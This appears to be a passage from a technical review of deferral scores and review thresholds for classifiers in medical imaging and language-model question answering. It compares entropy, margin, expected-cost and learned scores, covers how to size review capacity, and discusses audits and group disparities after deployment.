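Clinical studies often test one score and report that deferral works, so they don't show which score works best. Sharma's brain tumour study, for example, used the entropy of the average prediction from 20 dropout passes, and tested two networks on 1,112 images. Deferring the 5% of images with the highest entropy raised the networks' accuracies from 96.2% and 96.4% to 98.0% on the remaining images. For the first network, the roughly 56 deferred images included about half of its 43 errors, while a random 56 would have included about two.

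Entropy was clearly useful, but Sharma did not compare it with a top-two margin or the maximum-probability score. In most errors, the networks confused glioma and meningioma, two of the three tumour types. If the uncertainty on those images was also mainly between these two classes, a margin would probably have deferred many of the same images that entropy did. Sharma had also trained the networks with label smoothing and found them underconfident, the condition in which Cattelan and Silva saw untuned entropy do badly. Sharma used a temperature to correct the probabilities from single passes, but ranked the images by the entropy of the uncorrected average, so entropy may not have performed as well as it could.

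The study repeated each training run with five random seeds. For the second network, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.7%, but AURC ranged from 0.003 to 0.020. Bootstrapping the test images from one run can't measure this variation. An operator who plans to retrain the model should compare the scores over several runs, or repeat the comparison after each retraining.

Sadib and colleagues compared deferral scores for a five-member ensemble that classified thyroid nodules as benign or malignant. Their main score was mutual information, and the alternatives were the variance of the members' probabilities and the maximum-probability score. They did not include a separate margin score, but with two classes it would have ranked the images the same way as the maximum-probability score.

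Mutual information was the worst of the three scores at finding errors. Its average AURC was 0.045, compared with 0.036 for the variance and 0.031 for the maximum-probability score, and the order was the same in all five rounds. Bootstrapping with the same images for each score confirmed that mutual information was worse than either alternative. One reason may be that mutual information is low for ambiguous nodules when all the ensemble members predict similar probabilities. Because the task had only two classes, the result can't be used to judge the effect of disagreement about classes below the top two.

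The differences were less clear in the full triage policy, which also used probability thresholds to recommend a biopsy, advise against one or send the image to a radiologist. With a target of letting 80% of images past the uncertainty check, the policy sent 31.1% of images to a radiologist when it used mutual information, 30.0% when it used the variance and 32.3% when it used the maximum-probability score. Of 3,574 malignant images, it advised against a biopsy for 14 with mutual information, about 8 with the variance and about 5 with the maximum-probability score. The maximum-probability score missed the fewest cancers but needed the most reviews, and the confidence intervals for the three scores overlapped.

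The held-out images came from the same collection as the training images, and the results did not hold on a second collection. Sadib and colleagues trained a final ensemble on the original collection and applied it, with its thresholds unchanged, to 614 images from the second. The AUC for distinguishing malignant from benign nodules was 0.79, compared with 0.94 in the original tests. At the same 80% target, the policy based on mutual information sent 63% of the images to a radiologist, about twice the share in the original collection.

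## Combining scores and setting the deferral threshold

A single score can miss cases that another would catch, so an operator may want to use two. Gillis and colleagues suggest adding an all-class term to VGMU, "applied only when the margin is ambiguous", so clear cases would need only VGMU, which takes less compute. They did not test this hybrid.

They suggest it partly for decisions in which the penalty depends on the class, but it would fail in those cases. Photograph B in the earlier skin-lesion example has a 4% probability of melanoma but a margin of 0.84, which few people would call ambiguous. The extra term therefore never takes effect, and the system keeps a prediction with an expected penalty of 4.06, compared with 1 for a review.

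A broader definition of "ambiguous" would help only if it included almost every margin. If missing a melanoma is as bad as doing 100 reviews, a melanoma probability just over 1% justifies a review, even when nevus has all the remaining probability. The margin in that case is just under 0.98, so the added term would have to apply to every margin below 0.98. It would also have to be expected cost or something similar, because entropy is the same for photographs A and B.

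The switch is also in the wrong place when all errors cost the same. In the earlier ten-class example, the tail can change the decision only at margins between 0.90 and about 0.944, and the operator would defer everything below that range anyway. The hybrid could still help rank the ambiguous cases when reviewers don't have time for all of them.

### Either score or both

A safer way to combine two scores is to defer a case when either one exceeds its own limit. Suppose the operator gives a missed melanoma a weight of 100, any other error 1 and a review 0.5. The operator could then defer every lesion with a chance of error above 50% or a melanoma probability above 0.5%. Photograph B exceeds the second limit, so it would be deferred regardless of its margin.

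This rule misses cases that come close to both limits. A lesion with a 30% chance of error, including a 0.4% chance of melanoma, exceeds neither limit, although its expected cost is 0.70. An operator who trusts the costs and probabilities should therefore use one limit on expected cost. Two limits make more sense when the scores have no common unit, or when the organisation can't agree on the cost of a missed melanoma.

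Multiplying two scores has the opposite effect, because a case then needs a high value on both to reach a human early. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested a product of this kind on a network that labels each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background. The study crossed two ways of measuring uncertainty with three deferral rules. One measure was mutual information over 30 dropout passes. The other was test-time augmentation, which runs the network on flipped and rotated copies of the image and measures how much the answers vary. The rules were a single threshold for all images, a separate threshold that defers the same share of each image, and a threshold on

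u(1 − c)

where u is the uncertainty and c is 2|p − 0.5|. With two classes, c is the top-two margin.

In the headline results, augmentation with the per-image rule cut the error rate on kept pixels by 79.5%, compared with 55.1% for the product. But augmentation deferred 25% of pixels, while the product deferred only 12.1%. When both deferred 20%, augmentation cut the error rate by 61.3% and the product by 60.7%.

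At 10% deferral, dropout cut the error rate by 14.7% with a single threshold and by 38.6% with the product. Replacing dropout with augmentation raised the latter reduction only to 43.2%. Maganti concludes that the deferral rule matters as much as the uncertainty measure. A simpler explanation is that 1 − c is twice the maximum-probability score, which mutual information leaves out. The study did not test that score on its own.

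The product can also give obvious candidates for review a low rank. A pixel that every dropout pass puts at 50% has a u of zero, so it goes to the back of the queue. The product also misses confident errors, such as a thin vessel that the network labels as background. Maganti calls this the most important failure to explain to clinicians.

### Learning the rule from errors

An operator with enough labelled cases can train a model to combine the scores. In *DEGRE* (AAAI 2026), Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues trained a small network on held-out validation images to predict whether an ensemble's answer is wrong. The network's inputs are the highest average probability and a number they call disagreement. Its estimate of the chance of error becomes the deferral score.

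They tested ensembles of three and five networks on twelve collections of X-ray, CT and MRI images. On average, DEGRE reduced AURC by 68.2% compared with deferring by the ensemble's highest average probability. Other baselines used dropout variance, recalibrated probabilities and scores designed to detect unfamiliar images. The detailed results cover six collections. The table gives the AURC for five-member ensembles, where lower is better.

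| Collection | Highest average probability | Dropout variance | DEGRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, X-ray | 0.0009 | 0.0029 | 0.0008 |
| COVID-19, CT | 0.0058 | 0.0066 | 0.0020 |
| Intracranial haemorrhage, CT | 0.0221 | 0.0287 | 0.0043 |
| Head CT haemorrhage | 0.0334 | 0.0306 | 0.0089 |
| Brain tumour, MRI | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 |
| Brain cancer, MRI | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |

The two haemorrhage collections account for 91% of the total reduction from the first column to the last. The rates for the head CT scans are consistent with a test set of only 30 images. Both methods left two errors on these scans, but the baseline deferred five images and DEGRE deferred two. On the other haemorrhage collection, AURC fell by 81%, but the difference at the chosen thresholds was modest. Per 1,000 images, the baseline would defer 46 and leave 49 errors, while DEGRE would defer 74 and leave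 43.

These results don't show that disagreement helps, because the published formula for it is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which does not measure disagreement. With two classes, such as haemorrhage or none, the top probability determines this entropy. Entropy therefore adds no information, and the formulas don't explain the large gains on haemorrhage.

Nguyen Hong and colleagues also propose choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of penalties for low accuracy, missing the target deferral rate, and poor calibration. They aimed for 99% accuracy on kept images and 5% deferral. On intracranial haemorrhage, the five-member system reached 95.4% accuracy and deferred 7.4% of images. Minimising a weighted sum can move the system further from one target to bring it closer to another, so a clinic with a fixed number of reviewers needs a firm limit on the deferral rate instead.

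Adding a second signal is more likely to help when it contains information that the first lacks. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that give free-form answers to questions. One of its scores, semantic entropy, comes from sampling ten answers, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. It is zero when all ten answers mean the same thing. With Qwen3 4B, many questions scored close to zero, including some that the model got wrong.

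To find these confident errors, Phillips and colleagues added a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it starts to answer and predicts whether the answer will be correct. A second classifier combined the probe with the entropy. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set, the combination cut Qwen's excess AURC from 0.094 to 0.046. The rank correlation between the two signals was only 0.34 to 0.54 across the four models tested on TriviaQA, so each signal could add information the other lacked.

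The gain was less general than the paper's summary suggests. Across four small models and three sets of questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy improved excess AURC in seven of the twelve combinations and worsened it in five. The worst case was Ministral 8B on medical questions, where excess AURC rose from 0.161 to 0.271. That model answered only 23% of the questions correctly, and the probe alone was little better than chance at finding its errors.

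A better ranking did not always make thresholds more reliable. Phillips and colleagues set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30% on about 150 questions and checked them on another 150. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the average gap between the target and actual error rates grew from 4.5 to 7.7 percentage points, even though the ranking improved.

### Eighty reviews for a thousand cases

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 photographs a day and its dermatologists can review 80. If the answers can wait until evening, the clinic can rank the day's cases by score and review the top 80. If each patient needs an immediate answer, the clinic needs a threshold, such as the score that 8% of recent cases exceeded. The number of deferrals will then vary from day to day, with a standard deviation of about 8.6 if the cases are independent, and will exceed 80 on nearly half of all days. A threshold that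 defers 67 cases on average would exceed 80 on only about one day in twenty.

Now suppose the day's cases fall into four groups, all with a benign prediction:

| Cases | Chance of error | Probability of melanoma | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40% | 5% | 5.35 |
| 15 | 6% | 3% | 3.03 |
| 100 | 35% | 0 | 0.35 |
| 870 | 2% | 0 | 0.02 |

A missed melanoma has a loss of 100 and any other error has a loss of 1. If the clinic ranks cases by the maximum-probability score, it reviews the first group and 65 cases from the third. It leaves the whole second group to the model, so it misses a melanoma about every other day.

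The clinic could instead reserve 30 reviews for the cases with the highest expected cost from melanoma, which are the first two groups. The other 50 would go to the highest maximum-probability scores. But the top 50 on that list include the 15 cases in the first group, which already have a review. The number of different cases is

30 + 50 − 15 = 65

and 15 reviews would go unused. The clinic should therefore continue down the second list to the 65th case, which gives 30 + 65 − 15 = 80. For immediate answers, it should choose the two limits together, so that 8% of recent cases exceed at least one of them.

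The reserve moves 15 reviews from the third group to the second, compared with using the maximum-probability score alone. If the dermatologists make no mistakes, this lowers the expected cost by about 40 a day. The change is worthwhile whenever a missed melanoma costs more than about 11 times as much as another error, so the clinic doesn't need to know the exact ratio.

Ranking by expected cost alone would select the same 80 cases here, but the two methods can differ on unusual days. If 50 cases had a high melanoma probability, a reserve of 30 might be too small. If a new camera made the melanoma probabilities far too high, ranking by expected cost could use all 80 reviews on false alarms, whereas the reserve would limit them to 30 reviews.

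The figure of 80 has to allow enough time for each review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of reviews multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time available. At six minutes each, 80 reviews take eight hours. Doing 100 in the same time would leave less than five minutes each. The paper cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid.

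The right threshold can also change during the day. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the cost of a review depends on the current state of the system, since reviewers have limited capacity. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a reviewer's accuracy vary with the number of cases already seen, and sets lower and upper limits on the workload.

With so few reviews, it also matters which errors a reviewer can correct. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 144 answers for review from a set of 720 language-model answers, half of which were wrong. One ranked the answers by risk, and the other ranked them by risk multiplied by estimates of impact and ease of correction. Both selected almost only wrong answers, but about 43 of the first selection could be corrected from the available evidence, and 102 of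 the second. The benchmark assigned correctability by fixed rules, so the result is only weak evidence of what human reviewers could correct.

The second method also left more of the serious errors unreviewed because they were harder to correct. In one run, it selected none of the 60 answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. A clinic that favoured easy corrections could similarly neglect melanomas, which is another reason to reserve reviews for them.

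### Signs of failure after deployment

A drifting deferral rate is the easiest sign to notice, because measuring it requires no labels. If the threshold should defer 80 cases a day, a weekly average below 70 or above 90 is unlikely to be chance. The cause could be a new camera, different patients or a model upgrade that makes the ensemble members agree more. If the clinic always reviews the top 80 cases, the rate can't drift, so the clinic should track the score of the 80th case instead.

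A steady deferral rate does not prove that the system still works. When Maganti added mild noise and blur to the retinal images but kept deferring the same share of them, the reduction in the error rate from deferral fell from 45.6% to 7.9%. More generally, Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that neither current scores nor past labels can guarantee a maximum error rate for today's cases unless the operator assumes something about how error rates change over time.

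The clinic therefore needs to audit a random sample of the cases the model kept. It can't use the error rate among deferred cases instead, because the system selected those cases for being difficult. If the clinic uses 10 of its 80 daily reviews for audits, it will have audited 300 cases after 30 days. Six errors would suggest an error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%.

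Audits of this size are too small to detect rare, serious errors reliably. If one in 1,000 kept cases is a missed melanoma, an audit of 300 has about a 75% chance of finding none. The clinic could audit more of the cases just below the melanoma limit, weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, and track later diagnoses. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses two suitable measures: the share of all critical cases that the system released as harmless, and the share of released cases that were critical.

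Audits can take up much of the time that automation was meant to save. Deng simulated audits on three financial datasets, and the system automated 67% to 84% of decisions. Judging by the published totals, audits of automated cases made up roughly 30% to 57% of the reviewers' work. Auditing less would have reduced that work but delayed the evidence needed to automate more decisions.

Unequal error rates across groups are another sign, and an overall average can hide them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this on five datasets of images and text. Deferring more cases raised average accuracy on all five but helped some groups much less than others. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half of the cases raised the second-worst group's accuracy from 77% to 95%, but the worst group's only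 from 65% to 75%. When a network predicted hair colour from photographs of faces, deferring more cases lowered the worst group's accuracy, because the network was more likely to be wrong on that group when it was more confident.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem with group DRO, a training method that aims for similar accuracy across groups. But *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) found that group DRO made a toxicity classifier's confidence a poor guide to whether it was right, so deferral stopped working. An operator who retrains a model to treat groups more equally should therefore retest the deferral score for each group.

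The operator should also record how often the system defers each group. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) notes that a group's error rate can be low because the model deferred most of that group's cases. But a higher deferral rate is not necessarily unfair. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which concerns models that predict how students will answer questions, a threshold that deferred 20% of all predictions deferred 15–18% of those for younger students and 22–29% of those for older ones. The paper attributes the difference to older students' answers being harder to predict. Separate thresholds for each group could equalise the deferral rates, but they would shift human review towards predictions that are less likely to be wrong.
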